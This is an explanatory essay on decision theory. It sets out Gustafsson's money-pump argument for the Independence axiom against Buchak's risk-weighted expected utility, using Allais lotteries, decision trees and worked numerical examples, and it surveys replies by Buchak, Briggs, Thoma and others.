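# Gustafsson's money pump for the Independence axiom and risk-weighted utility

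## Independence and how risk-weighted utility breaks it

According to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, a rational agent assigns a number, a utility, to each possible outcome of an option, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the products and chooses the option with the highest total. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Tradeoffs* that a rational agent may also care about how good and bad outcomes are spread across a gamble. Her alternative, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), allows for this by giving up Independence, one of the axioms behind expected utility. Defenders of the axiom reply that such an agent can be exploited by a money pump, a series of offers in which it would pay for something it could have kept for free. Johan Gustafsson develops this reply in detail in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Is an agent that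 cares about risk in Buchak's way exploitable, and what follows if it is?

### The four axioms

The theory deals in prospects, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. A final outcome is a description of the world that covers everything the agent cares about. Write ApC for the prospect that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, where A and C may themselves be gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the classic axioms for preferences over prospects in 1944. In a slightly modernised form they are:

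- **Completeness.** Given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and Y to some other mixture of the two.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers A to B, it prefers ApC to BpC for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.

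The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out the representation theorem that follows from these four axioms. If an agent satisfies all four, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which can vary as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The agent need not calculate expected utilities, because the theorem derives the utilities from its preferences.

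The online essay *On The Independence Axiom* calls the first three axioms relatively uncontroversial and attributes most of the structure to the fourth, Independence. Independence makes value linear in probability, so an extra 1% chance of a prize must be worth the same whether it raises the chance from 10% to 11% or from 99% to 100%.

The axiom is intuitive. If the outcome is C, the agent gets the same thing from ApC and BpC. Otherwise, it gets A from ApC or B from BpC, and it prefers A, so there seems to be no reason to favor BpC. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, motivates the axiom with a coin toss between a trip to Freedonia and a trip to Sylvania. Adding some travel money to the Freedonia trip improves the whole prospect.

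But that example is only an easy case of Independence, because it swaps one final outcome for a better one, and Buchak's agents approve of every such swap. They violate Independence only when A or B is itself a gamble.

### The Allais choices

The best-known case of this kind comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. Picture a draw from a hundred tickets, with four lotteries on it:

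| | 1 ticket | 10 tickets | 89 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| L2 | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| L3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

L1 gives $1M for sure. L2 gives a 10% chance of $5M, an 89% chance of $1M and a 1% chance of nothing. L3 gives an 11% chance of $1M, and L4 gives a 10% chance of $5M. Many people prefer L1 to L2 because L2 risks leaving them with nothing when they could have had $1M for sure. The same people prefer L4 to L3 because they will probably get nothing in either case, and L4's prize is five times as large and only slightly less likely.

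No utility function fits both choices. If L1 has the higher expected utility in the first pair, then

u($1M) > 0.89 u($1M) + 0.10 u($5M) + 0.01 u($0),

which simplifies to 0.11 u($1M) > 0.10 u($5M) + 0.01 u($0). If L4 has the higher expected utility in the second pair, then

0.10 u($5M) + 0.90 u($0) > 0.11 u($1M) + 0.89 u($0),

which simplifies to the same inequality turned round. The 89 tickets drop out of both comparisons, and what remains is one choice posed twice.

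The encyclopedia attributes the Allais pattern to most people, but *Replies to Commentators* (Buchak 2017) reviews experiments with more mixed results. In two experiments that MacCrimmon published in 1968, roughly 40% of subjects made the Allais choices. When he asked which of two prepared justifications was more logical, 80% picked the Allais reasoning in the first experiment and 50% in the second. In Oliver's 2003 study, which used health outcomes instead of money, 14 of 38 subjects made the Allais choices. These results show that people can see a reason for the choices, though they don't show that the choices are rational.

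### Risk-weighted expected utility

Two people might prefer $50 to a coin flip between nothing and $100 for different reasons. In Buchak's example, Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more, while Bob values the second $50 as much as the first but would rather be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory has to describe both as people for whom extra money matters less and less.

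At higher stakes, that description implies choices that hardly anyone would make. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that if an expected utility maximizer with diminishing marginal utility turns down a fair coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 at every level of wealth, they must also turn down one between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum, however large.

Buchak's remedy is to describe Bob with a separate function, r, that applies to probabilities. Order the outcomes of a gamble from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. Then

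REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(probability of getting at least xᵢ) × (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)), summing from i = 2 to n.

The risk-weighted utility of a gamble is the utility of its worst outcome plus each step up in utility to a better outcome, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of getting an outcome at least that good. The function r never decreases, and it satisfies r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula is equivalent to expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent avoids risk, so a gain with probability one half gets a weight of only one quarter. Such an agent, if it values money linearly, values a coin flip between $0 and $100 at $25.

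Now take r(p) = p² and let nothing, $1M and $5M have utilities 0, 1 and 2. The four lotteries come out as follows:

- L1: 1
- L2: 0 + r(0.99) × 1 + r(0.10) × 1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901
- L3: 0 + r(0.11) × 1 = 0.0121
- L4: 0 + r(0.10) × 2 = 0.02

So the agent prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, which is the Allais pattern. An expected utility maximizer with the same utilities would value L1 through L4 at 1, 1.09, 0.11 and 0.20, and would choose L2 and L4. The two agents disagree about the first pair because they weight probabilities differently. When the chance of getting at least $1M falls from 100% to 99%, the risk-weighted agent values the lottery 0.0199 less, about twice the drop for the expected utility maximizer. A 10% chance of getting $5M instead of $1M adds 0.01 for the risk-weighted agent and 0.10 for the expected utility maximizer.

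With this r, the pattern appears whenever the gain from nothing to $5M is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times the gain from nothing to $1M, so it doesn't depend on a precise choice of utilities.

To find the breach of Independence, let A be a 10/11 chance of $5M and otherwise nothing, let B be $1M for sure, and let p be 0.11. The agent values A at 2 × (10/11)², or about 1.65, and B at 1, so it prefers A to B. If C is $1M, then ApC is L2 and BpC is L1. Independence requires the agent to prefer L2, and it prefers L1. (If C is nothing, the comparison is between L4 and L3, and there the agent complies.)

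The calculation of A and B matters because, as Gustafsson points out, the Allais choices alone don't determine which of the two an agent prefers. An agent indifferent between them would violate only a stronger version of the axiom, which requires preferences over the mixtures to match preferences over the parts in every case, including indifference.

### Why Buchak thinks such an agent is rational

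In Buchak's argument about means and ends, utilities measure how much an agent wants each outcome, and probabilities measure how likely it thinks each one is. She holds that these leave open how willing an agent should be to give up a guarantee of something decent for a chance of something much better.

Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, describes someone choosing between a stable, dull job with utility 4 and a start-up with a 20% chance of utility 1, 50% of 4, 29% of 6 and 1% of 7. The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, slightly higher than the stable job's. With r(p) = p², the start-up is worth only 3.10, well below the stable job. Two people could therefore agree on every utility and probability and still choose differently, and Buchak sees no mistake in either choice. Under expected utility theory only the average counts, but she thinks rationality lets the agent decide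 whether anything else does.

The agent with r(p) = p² believes that a fair coin lands heads half the time, whatever the stakes, so r is not a kind of pessimism. The agent's preferences also obey axioms, though weaker ones than those of expected utility theory. Suppose it would accept $20 less on tails in return for $10 more on heads when heads is the worse side of the bet. An expected utility maximizer who accepted that exchange would also have to accept it when heads is the better side, provided the sums were worth the same to it in both cases. Buchak's agent may refuse, because the exchange now lowers the worse outcome to raise the better one. When the gambles being compared rank the possible states in the same order, Buchak requires the agent's tradeoffs to be as consistent as an expected utility maximizer's.

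Buchak's theory has a problem even if nobody exploits the agent. When one gamble sits inside another, its contribution to the whole depends on the rest of the larger gamble, so the agent can't work out its value once and reuse it. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg used this to challenge the theory's treatment of the Allais example. They observed that a million dollars is really a gamble over the lives one might lead with it, and replaced each prize with a bell curve of utilities centred on 0, 1 or 2. With a spread (standard deviation) of 0.2 or more, no risk function of the form r(p) = pˣ recovers the Allais choices. With a spread of 0.1, only exponents between 2.05 and 2.9 do.

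Buchak answers first that lopsided curves are more realistic, since having a million mostly removes the bad possibilities, and that the pattern returns when the curves are suitably lopsided. Her second answer is that people considering a thought experiment take the prizes at face value. This second answer seems enough to keep the Allais case as an illustration of a kind of reasoning, but it makes the case weaker evidence about choices over real money. Neither answer affects the question of exploitation, which arises for any agent with preferences of this shape.

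### What she keeps

Buchak accepts stochastic dominance. One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of doing at least that well, and for some outcome a higher chance. Because r never decreases, an REU maximizer never prefers the dominated lottery. If r strictly increases, as p² does, it always prefers the dominating one. So in a single choice this agent never picks a dominated lottery and never pays a dollar for a prospect it could have for free at that moment, which means an exploiter has to use a sequence of choices.

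In *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book of the same title, the philosopher Arif Ahmed objects that she doesn't take dominance reasoning far enough. Suppose an agent prefers lottery ticket X to lottery ticket Y and is offered two bets on a coin toss. One gives it X on heads, the other gives it Y on heads, and both charge the same fee on tails. It seems obvious to Ahmed that the agent should take the bet with X, but Buchak's theory doesn't guarantee that it will. She accepts dominance when bets are compared state by state, where a state settles everything down to which ticket wins. She rejects it for coarser events such as heads, because the agent may prefer X given heads even though Y pays more in some of the states where the coin lands heads.

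Ahmed replies that the best reasons for the narrow principle also support the broad one. But the broad principle is nearly a restatement of Independence, so anyone who doubts Independence will doubt it too. Sequences of choices offer a way to argue for Independence without assuming it.

### Decision trees and kinds of chooser

A decision tree shows such a sequence from left to right. Squares are points where the agent chooses, and circles are points where chance decides, with a probability on each branch. The tips show what the agent ends up with. A plan specifies a choice at every square the agent might reach, and combining the probabilities along each path gives the plan's prospect.

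A small decision tree built from the Allais lotteries starts with a chance node. With probability 0.89, the agent receives $1M and the tree ends. With probability 0.11, it reaches a choice node, where it chooses between A (a 10/11 chance of $5M) and B ($1M for sure). For an agent with r(p) = p², the plan to take B has the prospect L1, worth 1, and the plan to take A has the prospect L2, worth 0.9901. Before the draw, the agent therefore prefers the plan to take B. At the choice node, the 0.89 chance of $1M is gone, and the agent prefers A, now worth 1.65, to B, worth 1, even though its utilities and r haven't changed.

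What it does about this depends on how it handles its own future, and *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes several approaches:

- A **myopic** chooser treats each choice as if it were the only one it would ever make. It has no plan, and at the square it takes A.
- A **naive** chooser surveys the available plans and sets out on the one it likes best, without asking whether it will stick to it. It sets out to take B and then takes A.
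- A **sophisticated** chooser uses backward induction. It starts from the last square, predicts that it would take A there, and from the outset values the whole tree at 0.9901.
- A **resolute** chooser adopts the plan to take B and carries it out, even though without the plan it would have taken A.

Backward induction assumes what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the premise that what is rational at a choice node depends only on what the agent can still reach from it. Resolute choosers reject this premise, at least in practice, because they let an earlier plan decide a later choice. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak maintains that her agents can be rational over time as either sophisticated or resolute choosers.

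The sophisticated chooser loses no money in this tree. But it knows before the draw that it will get L2, though it prefers L1, and it will act on that knowledge if someone makes it an offer then.

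## How to build the money pump, step by step

An exploiter can make money from such an agent by selling it protection against its own later choice. Gustafsson's version in *Money-Pump Arguments*, the Independence Money Pump, works on any agent that prefers A to B but BpC to ApC. Howard Raiffa built related examples in the 1960s, and Peter Hammond did so in the 1980s. Katie Steele's *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010) reworks Hammond's argument so that the agent ends up with a sure loss.

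### The recipe

The exploiter proceeds as follows:

1. Find prospects A, B and C and a probability p such that the agent prefers A to B but prefers BpC to ApC.
2. Choose a fee small enough that the agent still prefers BpC minus the fee to ApC. BpC minus the fee is a souring of BpC, meaning the same prospect except that the agent is certain to be slightly worse off.
3. Let the agent start with BpC, and tell it everything that will follow.
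4. Ask for the fee. If the agent pays, it keeps the soured BpC and receives no more offers.
5. If the agent refuses, wait to see whether the event with probability p occurs. If it does, the agent now holds B, and the exploiter offers A in exchange. If it doesn't, the agent holds C and the dealings are over.

An agent that turned down both offers would keep BpC without paying. But it prefers A to B, so it can foresee that it would accept A if the event occurred. Refusing to pay the fee therefore amounts to choosing ApC, which it likes less than paying.

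The agent has to know the whole scheme from the start, because losing money to someone better informed isn't necessarily irrational. The fee can be anything the agent cares about. Money won't work if the agent doesn't care about it, because then giving it away for nothing isn't irrational.

### The pump with numbers

In this example, the agent has r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1M and $5M. As before, A is a 10/11 chance of $5M, B and C are both $1M for sure, and p is 0.11. Because B and C are the same, the agent starts with $1M. The event is drawing one of the first eleven of the hundred Allais tickets. Ten of those eleven tickets would pay $5M under A. Before the second offer, the agent learns only whether the event happened.

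Suppose the fee is $5,000, and utility rises in a straight line up to $1M, so that the fee costs the agent 0.005. It has three plans to choose from:

| Plan | What the agent gets | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the fee | $995,000 for sure | 0.995 |
| Refuse, then keep B | $1M for sure | 1 |
| Refuse, then swap B for A | 10% chance of $5M, 89% of $1M, 1% of nothing | 0.9901 |

The agent likes the second plan best. But if one of the first eleven tickets comes up, the agent will take A, worth about 1.65, over $1M, worth 1. A sophisticated agent foresees this, so it compares 0.995 for paying with 0.9901 for refusing, and pays. Whichever ticket comes up, it has $5,000 less than if it had turned down both offers.

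The same reasoning works for any fee below $9,900. The limit depends on how much the agent wants $5M. If $5M had a utility of 1.3, the limit would be $16,900, and if it had a utility of 2.9, the limit would be only $900. So the agent can lose most when it finds A only slightly attractive, because then the chance of $5M does little to make up for the 1% risk of nothing. For Gustafsson, the size of the loss doesn't matter, since paying anything for what one could have kept for free is a sign of irrationality.

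If the agent chooses as expected, the exploiter never has to hand over A, which is worth about $4.5M on average, for only $1M. But an agent that refused the fee and later took A would cost the exploiter $390,000 on average, allowing for the 11% chance of the event. The scheme is therefore safe only if the exploiter knows well what the agent prefers and how it chooses.

### How other agents fare in the same tree

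An expected utility maximizer with the same utilities would also take A at the second offer. But it values refusing at 1.09, above 0.995, so it does not pay the fee.

No choice of prizes would change this. If an expected utility maximizer prefers A to B, then by Independence it also prefers ApC to BpC, so refusing leads to something better than what it started with. If it prefers B to A, it will turn down the second offer and keep BpC for free. If it is indifferent between A and B, it is also indifferent between ApC and BpC, so it has no reason to pay.

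A naive chooser with r(p) = p² plans to refuse both offers, because that has the highest value. It doesn't pay the fee, but if one of the first eleven tickets comes up, it abandons the plan and takes A. It has saved $5,000 and ended up with a prospect worth 0.9901, which it initially ranked below paying.

The exploiter can also take the naive chooser's money by rearranging the offers. Suppose the chooser starts with the 0.9901 lottery. The exploiter offers to replace it with $995,000 for sure, plus the right to swap back to A, still minus the $5,000, if one of the first eleven tickets comes up. The chooser accepts, intending to keep the sure money, but swaps back if one of those tickets comes up. It ends up with its original lottery minus $5,000 on every ticket. A sophisticated chooser would foresee the swap and keep the original lottery.

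A resolute chooser with r(p) = p² refuses both offers, as it planned, and keeps its $1M. So the sophisticated risk-weighted agent is the only one in the original tree that pays.

### What the argument assumes

Gustafsson lists six premises for this pump. Four of them are there to show that the agent would pay:

- Backward induction: the agent predicts its later choices and plans around them. Otherwise it wouldn't treat refusing the fee as choosing ApC.
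- Decision-Tree Separability: at the second offer, only A and B matter. Otherwise the agent's earlier plan might give it a reason to keep B.
- Unidimensional Continuity of Preference: an agent that prefers one prospect to another prefers it by some margin, so there is some fee it would pay. Here the formula gives the margin directly, as 0.0099. If the agent cares only about whole dollars, the exploiter can ask for a small chance of a dollar instead.
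- Possibility: an agent could face this tree, with all of its plans open to it. One could deny this if the outcomes couldn't occur in the required order, or if they changed in some way that matters to the agent when they did.

The remaining two premises turn the payment into a charge of irrationality:

- The Principle of Unexploitability: it is irrational to end up knowingly with a souring of what one could have had by walking away from every offer.
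- Preferential Invulnerability: preferences that would force a breach of rationality in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. This makes it irrelevant how likely the agent is to meet an exploiter.

Someone who rejects either of these last two premises can accept that the agent would lose money and still deny that its preferences are irrational. Whether the agent is exploitable and whether it is irrational therefore need separate arguments.

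Backward induction is controversial in some trees because it can require an agent to keep trusting its own rationality after it has made an irrational choice. This tree avoids the problem, since an agent that pays has no further choices to make. Suppose refusing the fee were rational. Then the agent could reach the second offer without having made a mistake, so it would still be rational there and would take A. Foreseeing this at the start, it would count refusing as choosing ApC, which it likes less than paying. So refusing can't be rational.

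### Agents known only by their Allais choices

The simple pump requires the agent to have a preference between A and B, which the Allais choices alone don't establish. If it prefers A to $1M, the exploiter can use the tree above. If it prefers $1M to A, the exploiter can let C be nothing instead, because mixing in an 89% chance of nothing reverses the preference, so the agent prefers L4 (a 10% chance of $5M) to L3 (an 11% chance of $1M). It would start with L4 and pay to avoid a swap that would leave it with L3. Only an agent exactly indifferent between A and $1M escapes.

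With r(p) = p², no agent with Allais preferences is in that position. An agent makes the Allais choices only if it values $5M between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much as $1M. It prefers A to $1M whenever that ratio is above 1.21, because (10/11)² times the ratio is then more than 1. So the simple pump already works on every such agent with Allais preferences.

*Money-Pump Arguments* has a second money pump, the Constant-Outcomes Money Pump, adapted from Raiffa. It works on an agent with a different r, or one whose Allais choices are all the exploiter knows about it. The agent starts with a coin toss that gives it L3 on heads and L2 on tails. After the toss, the exploiter will offer to exchange the lottery the agent holds, plus two fees, for the one it prefers, which is L4 on heads and L1 on tails. Before the toss, the exploiter offers to cancel the later offer for one fee.

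The agent can foresee that it would accept the later offer however the coin landed. But a toss between L4 and L1 gives the same overall chances as a toss between L3 and L2, namely 5% for $5M, 50% for $1M and 45% for nothing. If the agent refuses to pay one fee now, it will end up with the same chances it started with, minus two fees, so it pays the one fee.

The arithmetic also works for the agent with r(p) = p², though the exploiter doesn't need it there. Suppose each fee lowers the utility of every outcome by 0.003. After heads, the agent prefers L4 minus two fees (0.014) to L3 (0.0121). After tails, it prefers L1 minus two fees (0.994) to L2 (0.9901). Before the toss, the gamble it holds is worth 0.305 with no fees, 0.302 with one fee, and 0.299 with two.

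This pump also requires a dominance principle. Suppose the outcomes of two gambles can be paired one to one, so that each outcome of the second is a souring of its partner in the first and is equally likely. The agent must then prefer the first gamble. Buchak can hardly object, because she accepts stochastic dominance, which is a stronger requirement.

Gustafsson introduces Independence with a different example, which doesn't work on this agent. In that example, someone would rather have $1M for sure than a 50% chance of $3M. But when both chances shrink by a third, to 2/3 for the $1M and 1/3 for the $3M, the same person would rather try for the $3M. With r(p) = p², the first preference requires $3M to be worth less than four times as much as $1M, and the second requires it to be worth more than four times as much. The same conflict arises for every risk function of the form r(p) = pᵏ, because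 mixing each of two prospects with the same chance of getting nothing reduces both values by the same factor, which preserves their order. To find a reversal with these functions, the exploiter needs a C that is better than the worst outcome of A or B, as $1M is in the Allais case. With r(p) = p/(2 − p), which is also risk-averse, the $3M example works whenever $3M is worth between 2.5 and 3 times as much as $1M.

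### The version of Independence that expected utility theory needs

The simple pump establishes slightly less than the axiom in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It shows that an agent that prefers A to B must not prefer BpC to ApC. The axiom requires such an agent to prefer ApC to BpC, so it also rules out being indifferent between the two mixtures or unable to compare them.

Gustafsson uses an invented rule, Cancelling Utility Theory, to prove that the weaker version of Independence can't replace the axiom. The rule sorts outcomes into good, neutral and cancelling ones. The value of a prospect is its probability of a good outcome minus its probability of a cancelling one, or zero if that would be negative. Nobody would defend this rule, but an agent that follows it satisfies Completeness, Transitivity and Continuity, and never has the kind of reversal that the simple pump exploits. Yet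 the agent doesn't maximize expected utility. It prefers a good outcome to a neutral one, but if each is mixed half and half with a cancelling outcome, both mixtures are worth zero.

Now suppose the agent prefers A to B but is indifferent between ApC and BpC. Let A⁻ be A minus a fee small enough that the agent still prefers A⁻ to B. By stochastic dominance, the agent prefers ApC to A⁻pC, so by Transitivity it also prefers BpC to A⁻pC. Since it prefers A⁻ to B, it has the reversal that the simple pump needs, with A⁻ in place of A. Completeness rules out the remaining case, in which the agent can't compare ApC with BpC.

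The agent with r(p) = p² falls under this case if $5M is worth exactly 2.99 times as much to it as $1M. It values A at 2.47 and B at 1, but is indifferent between L1 and L2. If we take a dollar off every outcome of A, the agent prefers L1 to the resulting mixture but still prefers the reduced A to B.

If $5M is worth exactly 1.21 times as much as $1M, the agent is indifferent between A and B but prefers L1 to L2. This violates only the strongest version of Independence, which also covers indifference. A similar argument rules out these preferences, with the added premise that an agent always prefers a prospect to its souring.

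These extra premises don't weaken the argument against Buchak. Her formula gives every gamble a number, so her agents' preferences are complete and transitive, and they respect stochastic dominance. The premises matter more in an argument that every rational agent maximizes expected utility, because Completeness is open to dispute. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives separate money pumps for Completeness and Transitivity, and the argument for the full axiom is only as strong as those.

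### The argument without an exploiter

Gustafsson's earlier paper on sequential dominance reaches a similar conclusion without charging the agent a fee. It uses the small tree in which the agent gets $1M with probability 0.89 and otherwise chooses between A and B. Its main premise, the Principle of Prospect Guidance, is that a rational agent never follows a plan from any point it can reach if it prefers the prospect of another plan available there. Before the draw, the agent with r(p) = p² prefers the plan to take B, but if it reaches the choice, it prefers A. Whichever it would choose, it violates the principle at one of these two points. Preferential Invulnerability then implies that its preferences are irrational everywhere.

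This argument uses two premises instead of six, but it depends almost entirely on Prospect Guidance. A sophisticated chooser violates that principle before the draw, by following a plan it likes less than another, and a resolute chooser violates it at the choice between A and B. Anyone who thinks either chooser is rational will reject the principle, and they can't be persuaded to reconsider by a monetary loss, because neither chooser loses money in this tree.

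The paper also has an argument against Allais preferences alone, which is why it names Buchak's theory as one of its targets. In that argument, a coin toss decides whether the agent chooses between L3 and a soured L4 or between L2 and a soured L1. The agent takes the soured lottery either way, so it ends up with the same overall chances as it would have had with L3 and L2, minus a fee. But it doesn't lose on every ticket. If the coin lands tails and the ticket drawn is the one on which L2 pays nothing, the agent has nearly $1M because it took the soured L1.

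The paper only sketches money pumps, in its notes. The later book, which mentions Buchak only in notes, develops them in full and puts the exploiter's first offer at the start. An agent that accepts that offer ends up worse off than if it had refused, however the coin lands and whichever ticket comes up.

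## Ways to escape the pump and whether they work

Buchak does not appear to have published a direct reply to *Money-Pump Arguments*, but she had already answered two philosophers who objected that risk-weighted agents choose badly over time. Both answers are relevant to Gustafsson's decision tree.

### Looking ahead

In 2017 James Joyce described an agent called Jacob, who values money linearly and has r(p) = p². Jacob will visit two bookies who deal in the same bet, which pays $1 if an event with probability 0.3 occurs. The first will sell him the bet for 10 cents, and the second will buy it from him for 50 cents. If Jacob considers each offer alone, he turns both down, because he would pay at most 9 cents to buy the bet and would want at least 51 cents to sell it. He misses a sure gain of 40 cents.

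| Jacob's plan | If the event occurs | If it doesn't | Value to Jacob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only buy | +90 cents | −10 cents | −1 cent |
| Only sell | −50 cents | +50 cents | −1 cent |
| Do neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy and then sell | +40 cents | +40 cents | +40 cents |

Buchak answers that Jacob misses the money only if he is myopic. If he knows about both bookies, he can compare the four plans, see that buying and then selling is best, and carry it out.

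Joyce had expected Buchak to say that Jacob turns down the first bookie and then lowers his price for the second. She agrees with Joyce that this would make no sense, since turning down a bet leaves Jacob owning what he owned before. But buying the bet changes his position, because selling it then removes a risk instead of adding one, and his minimum price falls from 51 cents to 9. If Jacob has never heard of the second bookie, he may still miss out on the 40 cents, but Buchak sees nothing irrational in that. Gustafsson's argument likewise applies only to agents that know the whole scheme in advance.

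Jacob needs only foresight to escape the pump. When he reaches the second bookie holding the bet, he can take a sure 40 cents or keep a gamble that he values at −1 cent, and he prefers the 40 cents. He never has to act against his preferences.

Gustafsson's tree differs in this respect. The agent pays because it foresees that it would abandon its best plan and take A, the 10/11 chance of $5M. To carry out its best plan, as Jacob carries out his, the agent would have to turn down an option it values at 1.65 and keep one it values at 1.

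Ahmed has suggested a more cautious use of foresight, which *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses as self-regulation. A self-regulating agent avoids, if it can, any option that might lead it to a prospect it would not have chosen from the full list of plans. This helps some agents with cyclic preferences (those that prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X), but it doesn't help the risk-weighted agent. That agent would choose $1M for sure from the full list. Paying leads to $995,000 and refusing leads to L2, so the agent can't avoid a prospect it would not have chosen, and it compares the two as before.

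### Whether the better plan was available

A 2015 objection by Rachael Briggs is closer to the money pump. Rhoda, an agent who also has r(p) = p², must choose between L1 and L2. Before choosing, she may accept a small bonus that comes with the information whether one of the first eleven tickets has come up. Suppose the bonus adds 0.005 to the utility of every outcome. If she accepts and learns that one of those tickets has come up, she will choose A, so accepting amounts to L2 with a bonus, worth 0.9951. If she refuses, she can choose L1, worth 1, so she refuses. Yet she could have accepted and then taken the $1M anyway, which would have left her better off whichever ticket came up.

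Buchak agrees with Briggs that it is irrational to choose a plan when another available plan is better on every ticket, but she denies that the better plan was available to Rhoda. At the start, Rhoda can accept the bonus, but she can't make her later self take the $1M. Briggs replies that a plan can be available even if the agent can't choose all of it at one time. Rhoda only has to make two choices, and she can make each of them.

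For Buchak, how an agent should choose over time depends on what an agent is. On the time-slice view, a person is a series of selves, each of which decides for itself and can influence later ones only from outside, by setting up rewards or removing options. This view fits sophisticated choice, which treats one's future choices as fixed facts, but it means that no self ever has the better plan as an option. On the holistic view, the agent is the whole person over time. The better plan is then available, but the person has no reason to treat their future choices as fixed, so they should decide on a plan once and keep to it. Briggs needs both sophisticated choice and the availability of the better plan, and Buchak challenges defenders of expected utility to produce a view of agency that supports both.

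She reinforces this by splitting Rhoda into two people, one who decides about the bonus and one who decides between A and $1M. They end up with a result worse for both than another they could have reached. Something similar happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does best by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. On the standard view of such games, the result is unfortunate but neither player is irrational.

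Gustafsson answers this comparison in replying to Brian Hedden, who defends the time-slice view. He argues that the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma want different things, whereas the agent's selves in a money pump all have the same preferences and each knows what the earlier ones did, so they should have no trouble coordinating. This argument works less well against Buchak's agent than it first appears. The two Rhodas have the same preferences over prospects, but they want different things from the second choice. For the first Rhoda, taking A adds a 1% risk of ending up with nothing to an otherwise safe position, while the second knows that one of the eleven tickets has come up and considers A a gamble worth taking.

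Gustafsson can say that this conflict is the fault of the preferences, since an expected utility maximizer that learns something new never prefers to depart from the plan it made for that case. He concedes that the agent's first choice in a money pump seems rational given its preferences. He says he is criticizing the structure of those preferences, which prevents the agent from carrying out the better plan. This diagnosis seems right, but the dispute then becomes whether preferences are irrational because they set an agent's earlier and later choices against each other.

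Johanna Thoma addresses that question in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) by asking what the agent's ends are. If they include its attitudes to the gambles it faces at each moment, then an agent that pays the fee serves its ends as well as it can at every step, so it can't be faulted for choosing bad means. If only final outcomes count as ends, a sure loss of money is plainly a failure, but the agent's later preference for A doesn't by itself give it a reason to choose A, so it can keep its $1M without giving up its attitude to risk. Thoma concludes that on either view, the argument from sequences of choices doesn't show that rationality requires anything like Independence. She does not say which view is correct, but she warns that if attitudes to gambles count as ends, even the least controversial principles of choice under uncertainty become hard to defend.

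In reply, Gustafsson asks why an agent shouldn't be required to do well by both its preferences over the options it had at the start and its preferences over the options it has now. Thoma answers that these requirements conflict at the second offer for anyone who violates Independence. Gustafsson takes this as support for his argument, because an agent that can't avoid violating one requirement or the other is irrational, and an expected utility maximizer never faces the conflict. This will persuade someone who already accepts both requirements, but Thoma's point was that taking good means to one's ends requires meeting only one of them at a time.

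Gustafsson has a stronger case for the Principle of Unexploitability, because it requires less than Thoma's standard of doing well by one's initial preferences. It forbids knowingly paying for what one could have kept for free, but permits other departures from the plan that looked best at the start. Few people would want to give up this principle, and an agent that sticks to its plans can satisfy it.

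### Keeping to the plan

Buchak suggests that resolute choice, which escapes the pump, may be the best option for anyone who thinks that a person's selves have a unity that separate people lack. *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes six accounts of how an agent might be resolute and rejects all of them.

The most direct way to escape the pump is to follow the plan while preferring not to, an approach that Gustafsson attributes to David Gauthier and to Buchak's book. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to choose against one's preference at the moment of choice, because that preference already takes into account everything one cares about. Gauthier's defence is that an agent that adopts the plan and keeps to it ends up with $5,000 more, on every ticket, than one that pays the fee. Gustafsson responds, following Michael Bratman, that this comparison no longer applies at the second offer, because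 the agent prefers A and is now choosing between $1M and A rather than between keeping $1M and paying the fee.

The reply depends on Decision-Tree Separability, the premise that only what the agent can still reach matters. If this premise is true, the benefit of having had a plan is irrelevant at the second offer, but resolute choosers reject it. They accept that they would take A over $1M if offered that choice on its own, but deny that this settles what to do when the choice is part of a plan. Gustafsson also claims that the preference for A takes in everything the agent cares about. This doesn't remove the difficulty, because that preference comes from comparing the two prospects on their own.

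Resolute choice also has a drawback. If one of the eleven tickets comes up, the agent has to turn down a gamble that pays about $4.5M on average, only because of a plan it made when the gamble would have added a 1% risk of getting nothing. That risk is now 1 in 11, and the agent has already taken it into account in preferring A. Most people would find it hard to refuse at that point, and it isn't obvious that refusing would be wise. Still, an agent that can't refuse will lose money before the draw, and Separability doesn't explain why it is more rational to be that kind of agent.

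Another possible escape is a theory of rationality that judges whole series of choices directly. In a 2024 discussion of the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou's work, Thoma describes a proposal that, barring unexpected developments, an agent should not end up in a worse category of outcome than it could have reached. She calls the proposal revisionary because many decision theorists hold that rationality constrains an agent only at each moment. But if the proposal is correct, it gives resolute choosers the kind of principle they need to reject Separability.

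#### Changing one's preferences

In Edward McClennen's version, the agent revises its preferences when it adopts the plan, so at the second offer it prefers $1M to A and the plan doesn't conflict with its preferences. Gustafsson replies that "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments," because an agent that must acquire new preferences to escape exploitation has shown that something was wrong with the old ones.

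He also points out that revising one's preferences is an action, so the tree should include it as an option, and that option may cost money. If revising costs $6,000, the agent would end up with $994,000 by revising and $995,000 by paying the exploiter, so it pays the exploiter.

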